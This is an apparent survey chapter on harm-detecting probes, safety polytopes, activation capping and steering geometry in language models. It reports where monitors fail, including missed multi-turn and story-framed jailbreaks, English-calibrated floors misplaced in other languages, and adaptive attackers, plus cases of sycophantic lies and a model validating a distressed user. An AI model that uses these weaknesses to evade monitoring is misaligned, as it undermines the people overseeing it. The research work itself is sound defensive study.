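To compare classifiers overall, Kramár and colleagues combined the error rates, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71 per cent for the smaller Flash-Lite. The paper's text says one of the new probes beat all the prompted models, but in its detailed results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both did better than every probe. The probes and prompted models differ much more in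 cost than in error, since a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted model.

A probe and a prompted model can be combined using two thresholds. Requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are flagged, and only those in between go to the prompted model. Sending 8 per cent of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, so the size of this improvement is uncertain. These findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in versions of Gemini available to users.

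The new designs mostly solved the problem of length, but the chosen probe still missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several conversation turns and 42 per cent of those disguised as stories. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### What the boundary separates

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes that miss new kinds of attack have learned something other than harm, rather than an incomplete notion of it. The researchers fitted each boundary to the final-layer activations of a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, using one dataset of harmful prompts and one of benign prompts. Accuracy was above 98 per cent on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they report that it fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new datasets of harmful prompts. It fell most for Gemma 3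 27B, where one probe recognised none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection. On Dolly, a new set of benign prompts, accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points, because the probes mostly classified unfamiliar prompts of either kind as harmless.

These figures exaggerate how much information the probes had lost. Suppose the style of a new dataset lowers every projection on v by 4. The four harmful prompts on graph paper, which used to score 5.0 to 6.6, now score 1.0 to 2.6. The probe misses all of them because its threshold is 3.3. But the harmless prompts now score −4.6 to −2.0, so the ranking is still perfect, with an AUROC of 1. Accuracy on harmful prompts alone can't be used to tell a misplaced threshold from a useless direction. A misplaced threshold is still a serious fault in a monitor, because nobody can reset it separately for each source of requests.

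Wang and colleagues' control experiments test more directly what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases scored between 84 and 100 per cent on the familiar data. The harmful and harmless examples therefore differ in wording, so a probe could have scored well without detecting harm, although this doesn't show that it did.

They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts but keep the structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Depending on the model and dataset, the probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes correctly accepted 83 to 100 per cent of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words like "kill".

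None of these controls is perfect. GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". A reader might take that for a typo, so a high harm score isn't clearly a mistake. The probes also classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, including harmful ones, so they would probably have accepted reworded prompts anyway. Still, both results suggest the boundary depended heavily on phrasing.

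When Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether prompts were safe, the answers were at least 96.5 per cent correct on two harmful and two benign datasets. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and the probes had failed to find the information the models used. The probes' failure therefore does not show that activation space lacks a usable boundary.

Tsatsos compared probes with text-only classifiers on data where words are a less reliable sign of harm. The probes outperformed the classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, which keyword detection alone would not explain. On new prompts from other sources, they outperformed the classifiers by 0.03 to 0.20, but flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sounded harmful. The probes seem to have learned to detect a mixture of actual harm and the appearance of harm.

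Better training data can change the mix of cues a probe relies on. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) studied instructions that attackers hide in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page. On the standard test, a classifier using only text lengths and position in the conversation, without the model's activations, reached 0.91 to 0.98 AUROC. They then added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the attack and harmless text formatted like an attack. In familiar applications, the false alarm rate fell from 41–80 per cent to 4–27 per cent on attack-free conversations, and from 92–98 per cent to 3–16 per cent on harmless text formatted like an attack. In new applications false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks the probes detected depended on the model and the threshold.

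Another remedy is to restrict the probe to fewer coordinates. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had models adopt harmful and harmless personas and extracted the main directions in which the resulting activations differed. Probes for deception and sycophancy that used only these directions generalised better across ten datasets than probes that used the full activations.

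### One boundary or many?

A probe can fail on new data even if a general boundary exists, because its training data may have led it to a different boundary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make this argument about truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Some researchers had found a direction that worked across many topics, while others had found a different direction for each topic. The paper proposes that both kinds coexist, along with directions that work for some topics but not others.

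One study trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But they did little better than chance, at about 0.55 AUROC, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. They also failed on statements made under an instruction to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, which shows that a general direction existed but the narrower training sets had failed to reveal it.

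To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues adjusted the usual cosine for how the activations vary. If a and b are the weight vectors of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together, the Mahalanobis cosine is

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb).

The probes a = (1, 3) and b = (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8. If the first coordinate has a variance of 100 in the data, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the adjusted cosine is (100 − 9) / (100 + 9), or 0.83. The probes point in nearly opposite directions but give most inputs similar scores, because their weights differ only on the second coordinate, which varies much less than the first.

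Across pairs of datasets, the adjusted cosine accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. In simulations, its R² was always at least 0.95, while that of the ordinary cosine fell as low as 0.01. This close fit is not very surprising, because aᵀΣb is the covariance between the two probes' scores, which makes the adjusted cosine their correlation on the test data. A probe whose scores closely match those of a good probe will usually be good too. Calculating the adjusted cosine also requires a probe already trained on the new domain, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of lie that nobody has labelled yet. The results still show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence that two probes detect different things.

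Ying and colleagues then isolated directions of each kind. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this to get several general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logic to 100 per cent on a test about insider trading. After removing these directions and those shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. The directions these probes found were accurate on their own domain and close to chance elsewhere.

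The specific directions also steered better. On 1,024 factual questions put to Llama 3.1 8B, steering along them raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts changed the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 and 7 per cent, and mostly affected the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The test also suited directions learned from factual statements. However, the direction specific to sycophancy did worse than the general one.

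The study suggests training harm monitors on data as varied as possible, though they could still miss a new kind of deception. Training a model as an assistant may also change which boundaries transfer. Probes trained on all five kinds of statement except ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### Readable information and used information

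Beaglehole and colleagues give another reason why a direction that works well for a probe can work poorly for steering. Suppose English sentences lie at points (x, 0), with x between 0 and 10, and the Chinese translation of each lies at (x + 3, 1). The second coordinate alone separates the languages perfectly, so the best probe points along (0, 1). But turning a sentence into its translation requires adding (3, 1). In their experiments, Beaglehole and colleagues could still steer between languages with vectors from classifiers, and they consider the reason an open question.

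A probe that correctly detects a harmful request may still not predict how the model will respond. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to detect harmful requests gave this a score of 0.998, while one trained to predict harmful answers gave it 0.069. The model refused, so both probes were correct. A developer who used the first score to measure how safely the model behaves would count this refusal as a failure.

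The probe for harmful answers reads only the prompt, yet it reached 0.983 AUROC on Llama with requests it hadn't seen in training, and 0.973 when all the requests were harmful. On the other three models it reached 0.889 to 0.938. A probe trained with labels for the answers can therefore predict a lot about the coming answer from the prompt's activations. Li and colleagues used other models' verdicts as labels, so the probe may share those models' mistakes.

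In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that save computation by skipping some layers for some tokens. They intervened after the point where harm can be read from the activations. A probe at layer 16 detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. But for 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the model gave a harmful answer even though the activation at layer 20 was on the harmful side of the probe's boundary.

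They then had the model either run or skip one later layer while it processed the prompt. One prompt asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, and the layer-16 probe scored it as clearly harmful. The model refused when it ran layer 21 and wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The probe's score was the same both times because layer 21 comes after the probe.

The activation at layer 16 does have some influence on the model's response. When Li and Harris copied it from a request to exploit security flaws into a request to repair them, the model partially refused before explaining the repairs. Replacing the activation with a random vector of the same length didn't have this effect.

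Such reversals were uncommon. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, and running a skipped layer did the opposite in one, while 170 refusals stayed the same. Models that skip layers are also less safe. On one set of jailbreaks, one such model gave harmful answers 42 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the full model, so the 62 failures may overstate the problem in ordinary models. But even one reversal shows that the reading at layer 16 doesn't determine the answer. Even a probe trained to predict answers would give the same score before and after the change, so it would be wrong in one of the two cases. Its accuracy depends on the later layers working as they did when researchers collected the labels.

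## Safety as a region: polytopes, activation limits and curved surfaces

A probe has a single boundary, while a region has several limits that must all hold. The safe rectangle on graph paper had four:

x ≤ 3, −x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2.5, −y ≤ 3.

The scam email at (5, 2) breaks the limit x ≤ 3, the ninth prompt at (0, 5) breaks y ≤ 2.5, and the pipe-bomb request at (6, 3) breaks both. Because the limits are separate, a developer can change only the coordinates that are out of bounds. The smallest changes that bring these three activations into the rectangle move them to (3, 2), (0, 2.5) and (3, 2.5). The request for a new bank card at (2, 0) is already within both limits, so it doesn't move. Ordinary steering would add the same vector to all four activations.

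### Learning the limits from examples

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, call their version of this idea the Safety Polytope. A small "concept encoder" first applies a learned linear map to the activation and replaces negative results with zero, which gives a list of features f. Each limit k, also called a facet, has a learned direction φₖ and a threshold ξₖ. The activation counts as safe if

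φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k.

Training requires only texts labelled safe or unsafe, with no labels for the kind of harm. A safe text is penalised for every facet that it breaks or comes within a margin κ of breaking. The algorithm assigns each unsafe text one facet, which the text has to break by at least κ. A further penalty keeps most features at zero, which is meant to make each facet respond to one kind of harm.

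The method checks the activation before the model generates each new token. If the activation breaks a limit, the method searches for the closest activation that satisfies every limit, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the coordinates. The rest of the network then continues from the new activation. The search takes only a few approximate steps, so the new activation may still be outside the region.

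Chen and colleagues justify the shape with a theorem from reinforcement learning. If two policies each keep their expected harm within a limit, so does a policy that chooses between them by coin toss. The average features of safe policies therefore form a convex region. But the theorem is about averages over many outputs. It doesn't show that the point halfway between the activations for two safe answers is safe, because that point isn't the activation of a model that picks one of the answers at random.

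Because of the encoder, the safe region also needn't be convex in activation space. In the bomb-disposal example, the harmful strip was where the projection t on v lay between 3.3 and 8.3. If the encoder computes f₁ = max(0, t − 3.3) and f₂ = max(0, t − 5.8), the single limit f₁ − 2f₂ ≤ 0 holds when t is at most 3.3 or at least 8.3, and fails in between. One flat facet can therefore describe a safe region in two separate pieces, so the polytope doesn't depend on Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts are convex, at least not in the original space.

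Chen and colleagues tested the method against nine kinds of jailbreak, after training it on the three that worked best against each model. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.92 to 0.26 per cent in Llama 2 7B, from 55.77 to 3.25 per cent in Ministral 8B, and from 27.57 to 11.81 per cent in Qwen2 1.5B. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed.

Correcting activations did much less damage than refusing outright. When Ministral refused every request the polytope flagged, its MMLU score fell from 63.4 to 28.5 per cent. The polytope must therefore have flagged many ordinary exam questions, and the corrections were apparently too small to change the answers.

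An ordinary neural-network classifier of the same size was more accurate than the polytope at sorting safe from unsafe text (97.3 against 91.2 per cent for Llama). But steering with it stopped fewer attacks, so this is another case where the more accurate classifier gave worse control. The concept encoder cut the attack success rate for Ministral from 51.5 to 1.7 per cent on one set of tests, but made no clear difference for Qwen.

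Some facets specialised. When the researchers masked individual words in texts about child abuse, one facet responded mostly to bullying, another to kidnapping and a third to sexual content. Many others were rarely active. Increasing the number of facets from one to 40 raised Ministral's accuracy at classifying harm only from 76.8 to 82.5 per cent.

The main weakness is that the corrected Ministral wrote incoherent text under many attacks. A garbled answer is useless to an attacker, but the attack success rate doesn't distinguish it from a sensible refusal.

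### Flat sides, cones and cylinders

A safety region might have curved sides. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, from July 2026, compares three shapes on BeaverTails, a dataset labelled with 14 categories of harm. One is the polytope described above, but with features from a sparse autoencoder. With those features, two planes per category were usually enough.

A cone has a tip, an axis and an opening angle. An activation counts as unsafe if the angle between the axis and the line from the tip to the activation is smaller than the opening angle. These cones contain unsafe inputs, unlike the refusal cones described earlier, which contain directions for steering. The safe region is everything outside the cones, so its boundary can curve. At an opening angle of 90 degrees, a cone becomes one side of a plane. The cylinder is bounded by a pair of parallel planes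 and a maximum distance from an axis.

When the researchers fitted 36 constraints of each shape to all the categories together, using activations from Qwen3.5 9B, the cones were 95.6 per cent accurate, the cylinders 95.0 and the polytope 94.0. The gap may be due to scaling rather than curved sides. The cylinders beat the polytope even though 27 of the 36 had shrunk to a radius of zero, which left only their flat planes. The paper's explanation is that the cones and cylinders rescale every direction to the same length, while the polytope's directions varied in length from 4.9 to 17.3.

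Fitting each category separately gives a closer comparison. In the 12 categories with results for both shapes and the same starting method, the cone did better in five, the polytope did better in five, and they tied in two. The difference exceeded half a percentage point only in the child abuse category, where the cone scored 97.4 per cent and the polytope 95.7. The exact shape therefore makes little difference, at least on this dataset.

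High accuracy on familiar data also didn't provide much protection. In a test with 482 prompts, Qwen2 1.5B alone blocked 82.4 per cent of harmful requests and allowed 96.5 per cent of harmless ones. With the polytope added, it blocked 84.1 per cent of harmful requests but allowed only 89.3 per cent of harmless ones. The paper reports no tests against jailbreaks.

### Keeping the model in character

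In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) try to keep a chat model near its default character instead of enclosing harmlessness in a region. They start from the idea that a chat model can play many characters and that its training makes the helpful Assistant the default. Harmful behaviour may then appear when the model slips into another character.

To find the Assistant Axis, the researchers instructed Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost or a pirate. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which made 1,200 responses. The researchers used another model to judge whether each response was in character. They then averaged the activations over each role's responses, and did the same for responses in which the model behaved normally. The axis is the normal average minus the average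 of the roles that the model fully adopted.

This axis was close to the direction along which the roles varied most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in each model's middle layer. The default Assistant lay near one extreme of that direction but had intermediate values on the next nine directions. So the model's usual character is a location in a space of characters, and the axis measures only one of its coordinates.

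The intervention, activation capping, sets a minimum τ for the projection onto the axis. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0).

If τ is 3 and an activation has a projection of 1, the minimum is −2 and the rule adds 2v, which raises the projection to 3. An activation with a projection of 5 stays the same. "Capping" is a confusing name for this. In the clearer terms of *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), addition changes a projection p to p + s, a cap changes it to min(p, τ) and a floor changes it to max(p, τ). Lu and colleagues' rule is a floor. It bounds the projection only from below, so the allowed region at a single layer is a half-space.

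Lu and colleagues had to apply the rule at several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. To choose τ, they collected the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default Assistant and some from other characters, and tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability, and was also roughly where the average Assistant response lay. A floor at the Assistant's typical value probably alters many ordinary responses too, so the tests of ability are important evidence.

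Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without any intervention, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 per cent reduction would still leave a success rate of about 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the result would probably be slightly worse on new ones.

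Models also left the Assistant's range without a jailbreak. In simulated conversations, they stayed near it when helping with code or writing but drifted away when users described emotional distress or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, Qwen hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour.

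Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). The angel and demon personas lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues think it is "likely flawed" to assume that the Assistant corresponds to a single linear direction.

### A floor calibrated in English

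The default responses used to set the floor were all in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen3 32B, using 30 roles and 50 questions in translation. The cosine similarity between the English axis and those for other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had 0.886, so sampling noise explains only a small part of the difference between languages.

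They then compared the model's default state in each language with the English floor, averaged over the layers where Lu and colleagues applied it. Only the English default was above the floor, so in all 30 other languages capping would change the model's activations even when it was behaving normally. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web, where models also tend to be easier to jailbreak.

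Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Assistant in those languages is closer to role-playing, so a smaller push would take the model out of character. Alternatively, activations for Swahili text may differ from those for English text in many ways unrelated to character, and some of these differences could lower the projection onto the English axis. Either way, the floor would be in the wrong place. Yoo and colleagues measured only where the default states lie and didn't run the model with capping in other languages, so we don't know how much harm a misplaced floor does.

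The direction transferred between languages better than the floor did. Across nine languages, Qwen gave useful help with 51.1 per cent of harmful requests when a jailbreak told it to play an amoral character. Strong steering towards the Assistant lowered this to 22.9 per cent, and the English axis worked about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the Assistant with a language's own axis produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering with the English one. A developer could perhaps keep the English direction and set a separate floor for each language.

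### When a straight step leaves the region

Polytopes and floors have flat sides, and most steering moves activations in straight lines. Both can go wrong if the acceptable states form a curved surface, or manifold. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the acceptable states form a ring whose points are all about 5 from the origin. The points (5, 0) and (−3, 4) are both on the ring. Steering in a straight line from one to the other passes through their midpoint, (1, 2), which is only 2.2 from the origin and so is well inside the hole. The halfway point along the ring is about (2.2, 4.5), which is still acceptable.

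The average of all the states on the ring is the origin, so a method that represents "acceptable" by its mean picks an unacceptable point. No convex polytope in this space, and no set of floors, can include the whole ring and exclude the hole.

Something like this happens in real networks. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose predicted numbers follow a bell curve with a particular mean and spread. It reports that steering in a straight line from the average state for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 spread the predictions much too widely at 500. Steering along the curve of natural states kept the shape of the distribution.

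*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, May 2026) compared straight and curved steering more systematically. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with successive points along either the curve or a straight line. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday, whereas along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

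The researchers measured how far the model's answer probabilities strayed from those it produces naturally. Across tasks with weekdays, months, letters and ages, they strayed about 2.8 times as far on average along the straight path as along the curved one. In another experiment, the researchers searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers, without using the curve in the search. The paths they found resembled the curve more than a straight line. In a small model trained on a video game, the halfway point of a straight path between two positions produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

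Both paths begin and end at the same points, so the advantage is entirely in the steps between them. Those steps matter because people often want to move a model only part of the way. The method also requires knowing the order of the days or letters in advance. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, May 2026) removed the need for averages labelled in this way. Its method reliably reached the target answer in four arithmetic tasks, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were fewer possible answers.

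None of the May experiments concerns safety. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal and sycophancy to future work, and note that such concepts may not have a structure visible in the model's next word.

An earlier study, *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, March 2026), did test safety-related traits. Its method adds products of an activation's coordinates as extra coordinates, steers in a straight line in the expanded space, and translates the result back. In the ring example, x² and y² would become coordinates, and the ring's equation x² + y² = 25 would describe a flat surface. The study tested two small models on questions with two possible answers. The table gives the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that showed each trait.

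| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Phi-3.5 mini, straight | Phi-3.5 mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Seeking wealth | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Seeking power | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |

Curved steering did better in seven of the eight comparisons. But straight steering barely affected Phi, so part of the difference may come from a poor choice of layer or strength for the straight method. Straight steering was often better on written answers. In Llama, it raised a rudeness score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for curved steering, and it raised humour more in both models.

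Raval and colleagues also report distance ratios as direct evidence of curvature. They compressed activations into shorter lists of numbers, then divided the distance along a learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed versions. They interpret ratios other than 1 as a departure from flat geometry, but a flat surface would give a ratio of 2 if compression halved every distance. The steering results suggest that nonlinear methods can help with some safety-related traits, but not that the safe states form a curved surface.

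### Is there a separate subspace for safety?

All these methods assume that safety-related differences are distinct enough to act on without disturbing everything else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested a strong version of this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models. Three tests used the models' weights and one used their activations.

One study subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the directions of largest change as a candidate "safety subspace". It then trained the safe model further on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. A subspace specific to safety should contain a larger share of the harmful update than of the mathematical one, but this subspace contained about the same share of each. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace made both mathematical and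 harmful training more effective than keeping an equally large random part.

In the second test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematical. Full training on this mixture raised Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on mathematics from 74 to 81 per cent, and its harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.96 on a five-point scale. Removing the candidate subspace from the update reduced both increases together, so it didn't separate the harm from the improvement in mathematics.

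The third test compared the dominant directions of different weight updates. For two subspaces with perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, and dimensions k₁ and k₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors. The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful training overlapped more with mathematical training than with the original safety training, although one might expect harmful training and safety training to change the same part of the network in opposite ways.

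Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations from mathematics problems and two collections of harmful or toxic text. The two harmful collections sometimes overlapped more with the mathematics than with each other. They conclude that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs".

The activation test doesn't support that wording. Suppose the harmful activations are (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and the harmless ones are (−10, −1) and (10, −1). The horizontal direction accounts for 99 per cent of the squared length in both groups, so their dominant subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1, but the line y = 0 still separates the groups perfectly. Probes and polytopes are fitted using labels, so they can find such a difference even when it is a tiny part of the total variation. A probe could almost certainly tell mathematics problems from toxic text. The test does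 show that no large part of activation space is exclusive to harmful inputs.

The weight tests are more convincing, but they apply to a different kind of method. Some defences try to keep a model safe during further training by restricting changes to a supposed safety subspace, and these results suggest that they will also restrict useful learning. A safety-specific component could still exist among the smaller directions of change, but the methods tested wouldn't find it.

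The Safety Polytope and activation capping don't change the weights, and they intervene only when an activation crosses a fitted limit. They can therefore work even if safety has no subspace of its own. But because of the entanglement, pushing an activation back inside the limits could also disturb information that the model needs for writing, which would help explain why Ministral became incoherent under attack.

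## Human values as a set of directions

The methods described so far mostly treat safety as a single property, but people hold many values that often conflict. Someone deciding whether to leave a steady job for a risky one may care about both security and independence. Psychologists have mapped such conflicts, so researchers can check whether a language model's vectors for different values are arranged similarly.

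Saying that a model has a value, such as security, can mean three things. The model may represent the value as a concept, so that its activations differ between texts about security and other texts. It may express the value, for example by advising people to keep steady jobs. Or the value may guide the model, so that it also prefers the secure option when it plans a trip or edits a program, even if nobody has mentioned security. A model could do the first two without the third, just as a novelist can understand ambition and write convincing speeches for an ambitious character without being ambitious.

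### Two theories from psychology

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes values as broad goals that motivate people, and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone), support each other, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The best-known version has ten values in four groups: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The circle is based on questionnaire answers from many countries, which fit it only approximately.

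According to Moral Foundations Theory, judgments of right and wrong draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. Care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind groups together. On a rival account, people condemn violations of all these concerns for a single reason, perceived harm.

### Twenty vectors and a circle

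Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, compared steering vectors with a version of Schwartz's circle that has 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. On this circle, two values k steps apart should have a similarity of cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites.

The researchers assembled 26,428 examples, each with a question, an answer that appeals to a value and an answer that doesn't. Nearly all came from a collection of arguments that crowdworkers had labelled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question, used its premise as the first answer, and had a language model write the second. They sampled 200 examples per value to make and test the vectors.

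Four of their seven methods derive a vector from the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three optimise a vector to make the model favour the first answer. For each method, the researchers subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, then calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs. The subtraction matters because value vectors can share a large component. For example, the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1) have a cosine of 0.88, but subtracting their average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

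The rank correlation in the table measures whether values closer together on the circle also have more similar vectors. It is 1 if the two orderings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The last two columns show how much more often, in percentage points, the steered model chose the answer that fits the value.

| Method | Correlation, Qwen3.5 9B base | Correlation, Qwen3.5 9B instruct | Steering gain, Qwen base | Steering gain, Llama 3.1 8B |
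|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | – | – |
| *From activations* | | | | |
| Difference in means of autoencoder latents (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Difference in means (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Rotation towards the difference in means (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| Curved path (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *Optimised on answers* | | | | |
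| Preferred and rejected answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| One simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

The best method reached 0.51 in the base model and 0.33 after instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The optimised vectors steered Qwen about as well as most of the others, but their correlations with the circle were close to zero. Abootorabi and colleagues explain that a vector computed from activations reflects how the model represents the value, whereas optimisation can produce any vector that changes the answer. Steering gains were comparable only in Qwen. In Llama, three of the activation-based methods gained about 18 to 20 points, while the optimised vectors gained only 6 to 8.

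Within a model family, larger models fitted the circle better. With the difference-in-means method, the correlation rose from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9B model. But Gemma 4 31B, a much stronger model, reached only 0.38. The paper also gives two figures, 0.37 and 0.50, for the same method in Llama 3.1 8B, so the details of the setup seem to matter too.

The researchers then steered towards each value and measured the effect on the other 19. Methods whose vectors fitted the circle better were also better at promoting neighbouring values and suppressing opposite ones, with a correlation of 0.84 across 14 combinations of method and model. But the plain steering gain had a correlation of 0.78 with the same pattern, and 14 cases are too few to show that fit is the better predictor.

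### What a correlation of 0.51 leaves unexplained

Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so position on the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ranking of similarities. After instruction tuning, it accounts for about a tenth. Some of the unexplained variation may arise because the theory fits people imperfectly.

A correlation of this size doesn't require the vectors to form a circle either. Suppose a model's vectors only divided the 20 values into two halves of the circle, with a similarity of 1 for pairs in the same half and −1 for all other pairs. Their rank correlation with the circle would be about 0.55, even though they would contain no information about the order of values within each half.

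The labels may also have created some of the structure. Many arguments carry several value labels, and if neighbouring values share arguments, their vectors will be similar for that reason alone. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, which then made up about half of the sample, the best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31. The correlation for unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so they attribute part of the drop to the change of sample. The best method's correlation fell less with fresh arguments (to 0.45) and paraphrased ones (to 0.44). In all these checks, the correlation for the optimised vectors stayed near zero.

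The paper puts the probability of getting the 0.51 by chance below one in ten trillion. That estimate is too low, because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent although they come from only 20 vectors. The contrast between the two types of method, which appeared in both models, is more convincing.

The study therefore provides decent evidence that models represent relations between values, but much less evidence about whether values guide their behavior. The fit was best before instruction tuning, when a model will continue a villain's speech as readily as a sermon.

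### Opposed values and prompted values

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) found clear exceptions to the circle in an earlier study, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They trained linear classifiers for ten values on Llama 2 7B. When they asked GPT-4o for examples of "security", many were about digital or financial security, so a classifier could have learned those topics instead of the value. They therefore had GPT-4o write a counterpart to each example with the same setting and the opposite value.

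In the middle of the network, values from the same Schwartz group mostly had similar vectors, but some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, did too. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with that of humans. The similarity could also come from a component the vectors shared, since the researchers describe comparing them without first subtracting the average. Either way, the correlations in *Steering Geometry* are low enough to allow for many such exceptions.

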